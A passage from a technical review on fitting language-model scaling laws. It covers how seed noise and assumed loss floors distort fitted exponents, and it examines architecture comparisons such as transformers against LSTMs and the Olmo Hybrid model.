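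A curve could also fail more easily in Feng and Frank's study than in *Pixel is All You Need*, where results vary so much between seeds that a bend of a few percent would be hidden. Feng and Frank's losses were far more repeatable, with a median difference of 0.0009 nats when they reran their setup. With data that precise, a curve can miss by many standard deviations and still be off by only a small percentage. Such a curve might be good enough for a rough forecast, but not for comparing two exponents that differ by 0.03.

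### How much the losses vary from seed to seed

Pretraining loss usually varies very little between training runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three different samples of a billion tokens and got standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003 on losses near 3.0, at most 0.1 percent. The loss varies more for smaller models trained on less text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation was nearly as large when only the initial parameters or only the order of the data changed.

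Benchmark results are much less stable than pretraining loss. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy varied widely between seeds on most benchmarks, even when the data came in the same order, though HellaSwag was one of the more stable ones. Accuracy is noisier than loss, so these results overstate the problem for a fit to benchmark losses, but they show that benchmark results can vary even when pretraining loss is steady.

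The standard error formula for the slope converts noise in the loss into uncertainty in the exponent. With five sizes over a 16-fold range, noise of 0.1 percent in the loss gives a negligible standard error of 0.0006 for the difference between two exponents. Noise of 3 percent gives 0.019, and NCP-ArchPreview's loss on the HumanEval programs moved by about 3 percent between checkpoints. With that much noise, a difference of 0.03 between two architectures' exponents would be within the noise unless the researcher averaged over several seeds.

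A run that goes badly wrong can distort an average. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained nine additional seeds of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course in every run, with some outliers. In a fit with one seed per size, an outlier at the largest or smallest size would tilt the line, and there would be no way to identify it from the data.

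### R-squared across published models

All the fits above compare models from a single study. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 published transformers with up to 110 billion parameters, and fitted a power law in parameters and training tokens to the models' results on each benchmark. They used accuracy for most benchmarks and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) for the others.

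| Benchmark | Measure | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | accuracy | 0.85 |
| ARC Challenge | accuracy | 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | accuracy | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | accuracy | 0.80 |
| MMLU, five worked examples | accuracy | 0.80 |
| MMLU, no examples | accuracy | 0.74 |
| MathQA | Brier score | 0.70 |
| ANLI | Brier score | 0.61 |
| HumanEval | share solved | 0.61 |
| LAMBADA | accuracy | 0.55 |
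| LogiQA2 | Brier score | 0.50 |
| XNLI | Brier score | 0.41 |
| TruthfulQA | accuracy | 0.29 |

These values are much lower than those of a typical scaling study because the models differ in more than scale. For example, models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their training text do better on HumanEval and worse on several language benchmarks, so two models with equal parameters and tokens can have very different scores. Liu and colleagues reduced the average error of a more flexible predictor from 8.1 to 6.9 points on HumanEval, and from 9.5 to 6.9 on LAMBADA, by giving it information about the data and the design as well as the scale. Most of the influential features concerned the data or the scale. Other design choices, such as the type of normalisation, had small effects, though the collection contains only ordinary transformers.

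Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, appear to get worse with scale before they get better, a pattern no single power law can fit. The scores also vary little from model to model. Guessing the median score for every model gives an average error of only 3.7 points on TruthfulQA, against 15.7 on GSM8K. Although TruthfulQA had the lowest R-squared of the benchmarks and GSM8K the highest, a predictor that used only parameters and tokens was off by 2.8 points on TruthfulQA and 6.0 on GSM8K.

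A low value in this table therefore means that an exponent estimated from other people's published models mixes the effect of size with the effects of the models' training data. The benchmark may still scale well for a single architecture on fixed data.

### Reading a published fit

Many papers give too little information for a reader to apply these checks. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code and 17 provided the scores or checkpoints. Where a paper does list its losses, the following takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet:

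- Count the sizes and subtract the number of fitted constants. Some of the surveyed fits used only four points, which leaves one degree of freedom for a law with a floor.
- Refit the losses and plot the residuals of all the architectures together. If they bend the same way, suspect a floor or a training problem that the architectures share.
- Fit a straight line in log N as a rival, and compare how much variation each curve leaves unexplained.
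- Find the largest model outside the fit, and note how many times larger it is than the largest one inside and on which side of the prediction it landed. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far a scaling law remains accurate.
- Compare the difference between exponents with the seed-to-seed variation on the same benchmark, not on pretraining loss.
- Check how the paper counts parameters and compute, which 15 of the surveyed papers did not explain.
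- If the law includes a floor, look for the range of floors that fit almost as well, since Mlodozeniec and Frei showed how far such fits can diverge.

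## How the assumed loss floor changes the exponent

The assumed loss floor can change a fitted exponent by more than the exponents of the models being compared differ. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) show the size of this effect directly in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, where they fitted the same training runs in several ways. They compared optimisers, the rules that turn a model's prediction errors into changes to its parameters, while keeping the architecture the same. As in architecture comparisons, they wanted to know whether a new method has a steeper exponent than the standard one.

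They trained transformers with 45.7 million to 2.62 billion parameters on FineWeb, a large web-text dataset, using 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest run took about 0.01 petaflop-hours of compute and the largest about 220. A petaflop-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 operations, roughly an hour's work for one high-end GPU. For models with up to 664 million parameters, they searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change. For larger models, they extrapolated a fitted rule.

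### The same runs with and without a floor

For AdamW, the standard optimiser, fitting a pure power law in compute gave an exponent of about 0.044. Fitting a power law plus a floor gave a floor near 0.99 nats and an exponent of 0.065, almost 50 percent larger. The formula for the apparent exponent explains the difference. At one petaflop-hour the floor makes up 31 percent of the loss, so an exponent of 0.065 for the excess loss appears as 0.065 × 0.69 = 0.045 for the total loss.

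The exponent also depends on how the researcher counts compute. The paper refits the AdamW losses with three common formulas:

| What the compute formula counts | Exponent, no floor | R-squared | Fitted floor | Exponent, with floor | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters except embeddings | 0.043 | 0.9988 | 0.98 | 0.065 | 0.9998 |
| The same plus one embedding table | 0.048 | 0.9928 | 1.05 | 0.074 | 0.9971 |
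| Non-embedding parameters plus attention | 0.045 | 0.9979 | 1.01 | 0.069 | 0.9997 |

The choice of formula moves the exponent by up to 0.009, and the floor moves it by 0.022 to 0.026.

Ferbach and colleagues also capped the floor at different values and refitted, counting the embedding table. With a cap of 0.5 nats, the fitted floor was 0.12 and the exponent was 0.050. With a cap of 1 they were 0.37 and 0.055, and with a cap of 2 they were 0.89 and 0.068. They read this as evidence that the data do not determine a single exponent. But part of the spread must come from the fitting program, because each fitted floor is well below its cap, and a program that had found the best fit would return the same floor for every cap above that floor.

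### Two-regime power laws

To remove the ambiguity, Ferbach and colleagues fitted a sum of two power laws with a floor:

$$L(C) = a + b\,C^{-c} + e\,C^{-f}.$$

When the loss is fitted as two power-law terms plus a floor, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so it matters most at small scale and the other term governs large scale. One paper's fit gives exponents of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, with a floor of only 0.1 nats. The paper suggests that the exponents near 0.05 in earlier papers may be averages over the two regimes.

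The evidence for two regimes depends on whether the compute formula counts the embedding table. Without it, R-squared is 0.9998 for both the single power law with a floor and the two-regime law, which has two more constants. Their slopes are almost the same throughout the data, falling from about 0.050 at the smallest run to 0.040 at the largest. With the table included, the two-regime law fits much better, with an R-squared of 0.99996 against 0.9971. But counting the table multiplies the compute of the smallest model by 3.7 and that of the largest by only 1.05, which bends the curve at the small end. The fitted small-scale exponent for AdamW then rises from 0.125 to 0.211, so it partly reflects how the researchers counted compute.

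All three laws give a loss of 2.50 for the largest run. At a million petaflop-hours, about 4,500 times the compute of that run, the pure power law predicts 1.74, the two-regime law 1.82 and the single law with a floor 1.86. Because the curves are so shallow, the single law with a floor implies that reaching the same loss takes more than four times as much compute as under the pure power law.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead places the steeper regime later in training, with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 at first and about one third afterward. Those exponents describe the effect of more training data rather than the final losses of a series of models, so the two accounts may not conflict, but "two regimes" has no single agreed meaning.

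### Comparing exponents between optimisers and between studies

To compare optimisers, Ferbach and colleagues assumed that all of them could reach the same loss floor and fitted one floor to all the curves together. Under the single power law, five optimisers had exponents between 0.064 and 0.066. In the two-regime fits, the large-scale exponents were all 0.029 or 0.030. The team concludes that the gains from its new optimiser, ADANA, appear as a roughly constant downward shift of the curve rather than a steeper exponent, and calls for larger experiments to confirm this.

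The same paper reports that ADANA's compute advantage over AdamW grows with scale, up to a multiplier of about 1.4. Both statements can hold because a growing multiplier barely changes the exponent. If the multiplier rose from 1.0 to 1.4 over four orders of magnitude in compute, the exponents would differ by less than 0.002. Adding or removing the assumed loss floor shifts them by more than ten times that amount. Plotting the multiplier against scale is therefore a much more sensitive test than comparing exponents.

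Theory gives some support for assuming the same loss floor for all optimisers. In the theoretical law of *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), the irreducible loss is a separate term, and the optimiser changes only how fast the rest of the loss falls. The paper also finds that a quantity that is an exponent in the theory appears as a coefficient in the empirical law, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting equal fitted exponents.

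Most of the disagreement between studies comes from the fitting method. Ferbach and colleagues collected compute exponents from ten earlier papers. Nearly all are close to 0.05 when fitted without a floor, including those for GPT-3 and DeepSeek's models. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent is higher, about 0.15, because it describes only the loss above the floor, and a pure power law fitted to the same data gives about 0.05. For GPT-4, Ferbach and colleagues read the points off OpenAI's published figure and found 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. They conclude that exponents are hard to compare across studies that fitted them differently because the values are sensitive to the floor.

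### Fitting one slice at a time

Barkeshli and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about leaving the floor out, which they say can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Their method avoids a single formula for parameters and tokens together. They hold the number of training tokens D constant, fit a law in model size alone, and then repeat this for each value of D:

$$L(N)_D = E_D + A_D\,N^{-\alpha_D}.$$

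A second set of fits holds N constant instead of D and models loss as a power law in D. Each slice has its own floor, coefficient and exponent, so these fits can reveal an exponent that changes with scale, whereas the Chinchilla form assumes each exponent is the same across all the data.

The fitting program estimates all three constants together, starting from 40 initial guesses, and gives less weight to outliers. It would be simpler to subtract a floor first and then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the remainder, but Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this needs an extremely accurate floor, especially for the largest models, whose excess loss is smallest. Researchers rarely have such a value before fitting the curve.

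For six Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, including the floor in the fit nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error almost tenfold. On the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, separate fits at each model size gave data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, once two outliers were removed. Their error was about one sixth of the Chinchilla form's. They have many more constants, which gives them an advantage in this comparison, but the spread of exponents suggests that no single value describes the whole dataset. An architecture comparison needs fits across model size N at a fixed token count, and there were too few model sizes at any one token count to make them.

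The results also changed with the range of sizes in the fit, by amounts outside the confidence intervals. A floor fitted to a slice is therefore an estimate for one range of sizes and one token count.

### Curves that fit almost equally well

If the floor and the exponent can vary together, one may ask how many combinations fit a given dataset. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that the answer is not a number but a continuous region of values, and they measure its extent. For a law in one resource x, they rewrite the formula as

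$$L = E + K\,r^{\,s}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{x}{x_{\min}}, \quad K = A\,x_{\min}^{-\alpha}, \quad r = e^{-\alpha},$$

where x_min is the smallest scale in the data. Since s is never negative there, raising E, K or r can only raise the predicted loss at every data point. Suppose the program considers a box, meaning a range of values for each of the three constants. The lowest corner of the box gives the lowest prediction at each point and the highest corner gives the highest. If the measured losses lie so far outside these limits that every curve in the box must fit worse than the best one found so far, the program discards the whole box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each part. To map the near-best fits, it keeps the boxes in which even the worst curve is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

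In a test on ten synthetic points with a true floor of 0.5, an exponent of 0.21 and noise of 0.1 percent, the pairs of floor and exponent that fit within the tolerance formed a long, curved region. The tolerance was set generously to make this shape visible. Along the region, a higher floor goes with a steeper exponent, and the corresponding loss curves spread apart as the scale grows.

In their other synthetic example, where near-equal fits disagreed 74.6-fold in compute, every curve with a misfit within 1 percent of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 300 times the scale of the largest run. The data came from a curve with no floor, whose exponent is 0.47 at small scale and 0.33 beyond. That curve gives a loss of 0.045 at the same point, well below the predicted range. The fitted floors came from the change of exponent. The guarantee covers only curves of the assumed form,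 so it does not apply when an analyst mistakes a change of exponent for a floor.

The 14-fold to 146-fold disagreements on four published datasets come from a less exact procedure, because mapping all near-best fits of a law with five constants was too slow. Instead, each fit used a search for extreme curves from 20 starting points. This search could miss more extreme curves, so the true ranges can only be wider. Each loss was also treated as exact, although every run used a single seed.

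Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, defend fitting all five constants directly. Once the two exponents are fixed, the Chinchilla form is linear in the floor and the two coefficients, so non-negative least squares can find all three. Only the exponents are left to search over, and a computer can do that exhaustively. The method shows whether the program has found the best fit, but not how many other fits come close. Mlodozeniec and Frei also note that it requires squared errors in the raw loss, while in their experience fits to the logarithm of the loss extrapolate better.

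The same method works in a spreadsheet for a power law in model size N. For a chosen exponent α, a linear regression of the loss on N^(−α) gives the floor as its intercept.

### Why a benchmark's floor is harder to estimate

For ordinary text, the floor is the text's entropy, or unpredictability. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this entropy has no intrinsic definition, because nobody knows the true process that generates language, and they use the lowest fitted floor as a stand-in. Their value for educational web text is 3.18 nats per token, from shallow transformers with at most 100 tokens of context. Hoffmann and colleagues found 1.69 for another collection, and the runs of Ferbach and colleagues give about 1.0 or 0.1, depending on the formula. Differences in text, tokeniser and context length explain some of this variation, but not the gap between 1.0 and 0.1, since both values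 come from the same models.

A benchmark adds a second unknown. Let p be the distribution of reference answers that the benchmark's writers might have given to a problem, and let q be the distribution that a perfect predictor of the training text would assign. The lowest average loss that pretraining can approach is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy H(p) measures how much freedom the writers had. If a writer chooses between two equally likely phrasings once every five tokens, the entropy is ln 2 / 5, or 0.14 nats per token. A benchmark usually has only one reference answer per problem, so we cannot tell how many others the writer might have given.

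KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting with q when the answers come from p. It is large when the reference answers have a style that is rare in the training text, and worked examples in the prompt reduce it. The floor therefore depends on the training data and the prompt as well as the benchmark. Because the set of answers is fixed, a contaminated model can also memorise them and reach a loss below any floor.

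Each benchmark needs its own floor estimate, since people writing grade-school solutions and people writing Python functions have different amounts of freedom. Noise in the losses makes that estimate less certain. If a researcher fits one common floor to all ten losses of P and Q, and repeated runs vary by half a percent, the standard error of the floor is about 0.024 nats, against a true value of 0.30. With the 3 percent noise of NCP-ArchPreview's HumanEval loss, the standard error is about 0.14 nats, nearly half the floor.

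### No floor, separate floors or one shared floor

When comparing architectures on one benchmark, an analyst can leave out the loss floor, fit a separate floor for each architecture, or fit one floor for all of them. Even with a shared floor, each architecture still gets its own exponent.

Leaving out the loss floor is defensible when interpolating between measured sizes, but not when comparing exponents, because it can produce a false difference like the one between P and Q.

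Fitting a separate floor for each architecture removes the bias but makes the exponents much less precise. With noise of half a percent, the standard error is about 0.04 for P's exponent, 0.05 for Q's, and 0.06 for their difference. With five sizes per architecture, two exponents would have to differ by about 0.12 for the difference to be detectable. Worse, the fitted floors will usually differ by chance, and the fitted curve with the lower floor then has the lower loss at large enough scale, whatever its exponent.

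Fitting one floor for both architectures reduces the standard error of the difference between their exponents to about 0.014. The two can share a floor because it is a property of the answers and the training text, not of the model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares ways of training models on images and text, similarly argues that architectures with the same prediction objective share a floor, and fits one floor per objective.

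This argument has conditions:

- The architectures must use the same tokeniser, or the researcher must convert the losses to bits per byte.
- They must train on the same text and see the same prompts.
- Both must be able to use the whole problem. A model that can see only 50 tokens back has a higher floor than one that can see 2,000, however large it is.
- The number of training tokens should grow with model size. Otherwise the fitted floor includes the data term, which differs between architectures that learn at different speeds from the same text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that term is 0.54 nats at 20 billion tokens, so a design with a 10 percent smaller data coefficient would have a floor 0.05 nats lower.

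When either of the last two conditions fails, separate floors are appropriate, and the resulting wide uncertainty reflects the limits of the data.

Even a justified shared floor may have the wrong value. If the true floor is E and the analyst assumes E′, the apparent exponent at a given size becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{L - E}{L - E'}.$$

An error in E′ matters more for the architecture with the lower loss, because its L − E′ is smaller. Refitting P and Q with different shared floors gives:

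| Assumed floor for both | Exponent of P | Exponent of Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.239 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.35 | 0.362 | 0.406 |

P looks steeper when the floor is too low, and Q looks steeper when it is too high. At half a percent noise, floors of 0.25 and 0.35 are both about two standard errors from the true value, so an analyst could not say whether P or Q scales better. The remedy is to refit with a range of plausible floors and claim a steeper exponent only if the order of the exponents never changes. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* ran a test of this kind by lowering its floors to 5 percent of their fitted values. Every exponent fell, but the one for models that process images through a separate encoder was still 0.144, about twice the 0.073 for text. The predicted crossover points were less stable than that ranking.

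## Transformers against LSTMs and against a hybrid model

Transformers displaced LSTMs in language modelling, so the two are a natural pair to check for a real difference in exponents. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported that an LSTM predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as a transformer of the same size, but fell behind on later tokens. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted a slope to each architecture and found that the gap between the two grows with compute.

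### Exponents for two transformers and an LSTM

The MIT team trained three kinds of model on C4: a modern transformer, an early-style transformer and a single-layer LSTM. The early-style transformer undoes four changes made since 2017, to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Every model read sequences of 128 tokens and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. For each kind of model, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths and fitted a rule that set the learning rate in the main runs.

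Gundlach and colleagues used each architecture's compute frontier, the lowest loss that any model size had reached at each amount of compute. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from these losses and fitted a straight line to the logarithms, starting at 10^16 floating-point operations.

| Architecture | Exponent in compute | Coefficient | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
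| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

Doubling the compute cuts the excess loss by 6.2 percent for the modern transformer and by 4.5 percent for the LSTM, so the compute multiplier between them grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

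If we solve the two fitted laws for equal loss, as for P and Q, the multiplier grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so it rises 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in that compute. At the compute budgets of notable models in 2017, the multiplier is about 77, slightly above the 60 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published results.

Much of this is extrapolation. Judging by parameter and token counts, the largest runs used roughly 10^17 operations, but the LSTM's line reaches an excess loss of 2.5 only near 10^18. Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold reduction in compute, out of 3,360-fold for all the innovations they count.

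To test how sensitive the total is to the exponents, they made the difference between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the LSTM's fitted loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficient fixed instead. The coefficient is the line's height at one operation, so changing the slope while holding the coefficient fixed also shifts the line where the data are. The narrower range is therefore the fair test, and it still spans a factor of 74.

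### Could something else explain the LSTM's shallow slope?

Omitting the loss floor cannot explain the transformer's steeper slope. The omission made P look steeper than Q because P had the higher loss, but here the LSTM has the higher loss and the shallower slope. Between 10^16 and 10^17 operations, the fitted total loss falls from 4.70 to 4.16 for the transformer and from 5.26 to 4.78 for the LSTM. Without a floor, the exponents over that range would be 0.053 and 0.042, so the transformer would still be steeper. Gundlach and colleagues also refitted with floors from 1.6 to 2.2, and the exponents changed little.

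A higher floor for the LSTM could explain the difference in exponents. If its floor were about 2.8 nats, its exponent over the same tenfold range would match the transformer's 0.093. Such a floor is conceivable because training passes error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time. But when the team fitted a separate floor for each architecture, all three came out near 1.9 nats. This is only moderate evidence against a higher LSTM floor, because the floor and the exponent trade off against each other over such a short range.

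The size of the models matters more. The largest LSTM has a width of 384 and 20.5 million parameters, of which 19.3 million are in the embedding table for its 50,257-token vocabulary and about 1.2 million are in the recurrent layer. The table is also used to compute the output probabilities, so it accounts for most of the arithmetic too. As an LSTM widens, the recurrent layer grows with the square of the width and the table grows only linearly, so an exponent measured on models this small may not hold for much wider ones, where the recurrent layer dominates.

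The comparison is also uncertain because the LSTMs may not have been well tuned. In a small LSTM, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. That is about as large as the gap between the LSTM and the transformer at equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and say that better settings might exist. They tried two layers, which gave higher losses and a shallower slope.

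The team's 95 percent interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001, but the calculation treats many points from the same few training runs as independent. They expect tuning, the floor and the dataset to add more uncertainty than this. The intervals would also make the two transformers' exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, significantly different. The team treats them as equal, which is reasonable because the difference is small in practice. Extended over five orders of magnitude in compute, it changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.7, compared with 87 for the difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer.

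The short sequences probably make the LSTM look better than it would on longer ones, because Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind Transformers on later tokens. So the evidence that this LSTM scales worse is fairly good, but any estimate of the difference at large scale is close to a guess.

The result also does not extend to recurrent networks in general. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that processes a training text in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Over almost five orders of magnitude in compute, xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute. When they plotted loss against parameter count, the best models of both architectures at each level of compute fell close to one line. The advantage therefore came from xLSTM using fewer operations at a given size,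 which lets it be larger for the same compute.

### Olmo Hybrid and its 35 points per architecture

Hybrid models keep some of a transformer's attention layers, which can draw on every earlier token, and replace the rest with recurrent layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's transformer family. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet (GDN), and the fourth uses ordinary attention. GDN compresses the earlier text into a table of fixed size, erasing old information from the table where new information will be stored.

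For their scaling study they trained the transformer, the hybrid and a purely recurrent GDN model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data, optimiser settings and evaluation for all three. Each size needed only one long run, because at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter they lowered the learning rate to zero over a short stretch, measured the loss and then resumed. This gives 35 loss measurements for each architecture, each averaged over 11 collections of held-out text, including books, code and scientific papers.

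The free-exponent fit of the Chinchilla form estimates all five constants separately for each architecture. The shared-exponent fit sets α and β to 0.22, the mean of the free estimates, for all three architectures and estimates only the floor E and the coefficients A and B for each.

They measured uncertainty with the bootstrap. A program draws 35 points at random from the original 35, with replacement, so that some points appear several times and others not at all, and refits the law. The bootstrap interval for each constant, shown in brackets in the table, is the range containing the middle 95 percent of its estimates from 1,000 repetitions.

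| Fit | Constant | Transformer | Hybrid | Purely recurrent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | α | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.34) | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.27) | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.26) |
| Free | β | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.26) |
| Free | E | 1.65 (1.11 to 1.87) | 1.60 (1.25 to 1.72) | 1.46 (1.16 to 1.75) |
| Free | A | 109 (21 to 449) | 71 (25 to 145) | 36 (19 to 113) |
| Free | B | 83 (30 to 495) | 82 (37 to 220) | 103 (52 to 215) |
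| Shared | E | 1.55 (1.52 to 1.58) | 1.58 (1.56 to 1.59) | 1.61 (1.59 to 1.62) |
| Shared | A | 66.6 (61.9 to 69.4) | 65.1 (62.8 to 67.3) | 62.4 (60.5 to 64.8) |
| Shared | B | 94.9 (89.3 to 101.4) | 83.7 (79.9 to 87.0) | 90.8 (87.4 to 93.3) |

Every fit has an R-squared of at least 0.997 and residuals within about 1 percent, but the free exponents are too uncertain to compare. If the bootstrap estimates are treated as roughly normal, the standard error of the difference in α between the transformer and the hybrid is about 0.06. The two values would have to differ by 0.12, half the exponent, for the difference to be detectable. A gap proportionally as large as the one between the LSTM and the modern transformer would be 0.07, which is too small to detect in this study.

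The intervals for α are probably also too narrow, because the bootstrap resamples the five checkpoints of each run as if they were separate experiments. Resampling whole runs would be safer, though with only seven runs per architecture the intervals would be rough.

### What a shared exponent gains and what it assumes

Sharing the exponents shrinks the intervals. The interval for the transformer's B narrows from 30–495 to 89–101. It was so wide before because small changes in the slope changed B a lot, as they did P's coefficient.

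With the exponents shared, B is the only constant that differs reliably between the hybrid and the transformer, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that the hybrid learns more from each token. The hybrid's B is 12 percent lower (83.7 against 94.9). Because the exponent is only 0.22, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens, (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), to bring the data term equally low. The hybrid also appeared to have a lower floor when the exponents were fitted freely, but this reversed once the exponents were shared, and Merrill and colleagues regard it as a fitting artefact.

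A shared-exponent fit assumes that the architectures have the same exponent, which is part of what the comparison is meant to test. If the exponents differ, the difference shows up in the coefficients instead. In the free fits, the hybrid's data term at 10 billion tokens is 15 percent smaller than the transformer's, about the same gap as in the shared fit. But the free values of B are nearly the same, and almost all of the gap comes from a β of 0.219 instead of 0.213. The data support a lower coefficient with the same exponent about as well as they support the same coefficient with an exponent 0.006 higher. Over a further thousandfold increase in tokens, the two descriptions would differ by only 4 percent of a shrinking term, so the choice matters little for forecasting, but it matters a lot for any claim that an architecture does or does not change the exponent.

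Merrill and colleagues support the shared exponent with a theory. They treat language as a long list of separate tasks, some much rarer than others, which a model learns one at a time. A more expressive architecture can solve more of these tasks exactly and needs fewer examples for each, which lowers B without changing the exponents. The theory gives a token exponent of α/(1 + α), which is 0.18 when α is 0.22, but the fit sets the token exponent to 0.22. A recurrent layer that is probably less expressive under the theory also scaled about as well as the one they chose. They acknowledge that some other benefit of GDN might explain the gains.

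### How well the fitted laws predicted larger models

The team used the free fits to compute the lowest loss each architecture could reach at a given compute budget, with a bootstrap interval for the difference between architectures.

| Operations | Transformer | Hybrid | Interval for hybrid minus transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10^19 | 3.12 | 3.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
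| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

The hybrid's lead is reliable up to 10^20 operations, but its interval includes zero from about 10^21, the size of the largest runs. The projected token savings are also uncertain. They rise from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but the interval at 70 billion runs from 0.7 to 5.8, and the interval excludes 1 (no saving) only at 3 billion parameters.

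A log-log fit to the two loss columns gives an exponent of 0.044 for the transformer and 0.042 for the hybrid. Someone comparing architectures by raw-loss slope would therefore prefer the transformer, although the hybrid has the lower loss in every row. P and Q had the same problem.

Merrill and colleagues also had three finished models to check against, trained with up to about 1,100 times the compute of any model in the fit.

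| Model | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.9 trillion | 2.16 | 2.17 | 0.28% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | 2.05 | 2.02 | 1.69% |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.28% |

These are good predictions, and they put the two 7-billion-parameter models in the right order. But the gap between those two is only about 1.5 percent, which is smaller than the prediction error for the 32-billion model. The hybrid did lead at 7 billion parameters, where Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens. There is no 32-billion hybrid to test whether that lead persists at the larger size.

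### Testing the difference between two slopes

Requiring that two exponents' 95 percent intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether the exponents differ. Suppose both estimates have the same standard error, s. Their intervals just touch when the estimates are 3.92 s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times s, or 1.41 s, so the estimates differ by 2.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1 percent of the time. Exponents can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, as with P and Q. For overlap to match the usual 5 percent test, each interval would have to cover about 83 percent.

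The direct way is to fit both architectures in one regression. Let z be 0 for the baseline's points and 1 for the new architecture's:

$$\log L = c + d\,z - b\,x - \delta\,z\,x,$$

where x is the logarithm of size or compute, and L is the loss, or the excess loss if the analyst has a floor to subtract. The baseline's exponent is b, the new architecture's is b + δ, and the regression gives a standard error for δ itself. A shared-exponent fit is the same equation with δ set to zero. The analyst can then compare the two versions by their residuals, with a penalty for the extra constant, just as one compares a power law with a rival curve.

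If the two sets of residuals are related, the standard error of the difference has a third term:

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_1 - b_2) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(b_1)^2 + \mathrm{SE}(b_2)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_1, b_2)}.$$

When a shared data mixture or badly chosen learning rate raises both losses at one size, the covariance between the two slopes is positive and their difference is more certain than either slope.

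The bootstrap can also test whether two architectures' exponents differ. Each repetition refits both architectures and records the difference between their exponents. If the middle 95 percent of those differences excludes zero, the exponents differ. The Olmo Hybrid study bootstraps the difference in predicted losses, but for the constants it relies on whether the intervals overlap. For B, the conclusion also holds when the difference is tested directly, since 94.9 and 83.7 are about three standard errors apart. The floors fitted with a shared exponent are even more standard errors apart, at 1.55 for the transformer and 1.61 for the purely recurrent model. If the shared exponent is right, the purely recurrent model would have a higher loss than the transformer at very large scale, although it has a lower loss at small scale.

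### Regressing the ratio of two losses

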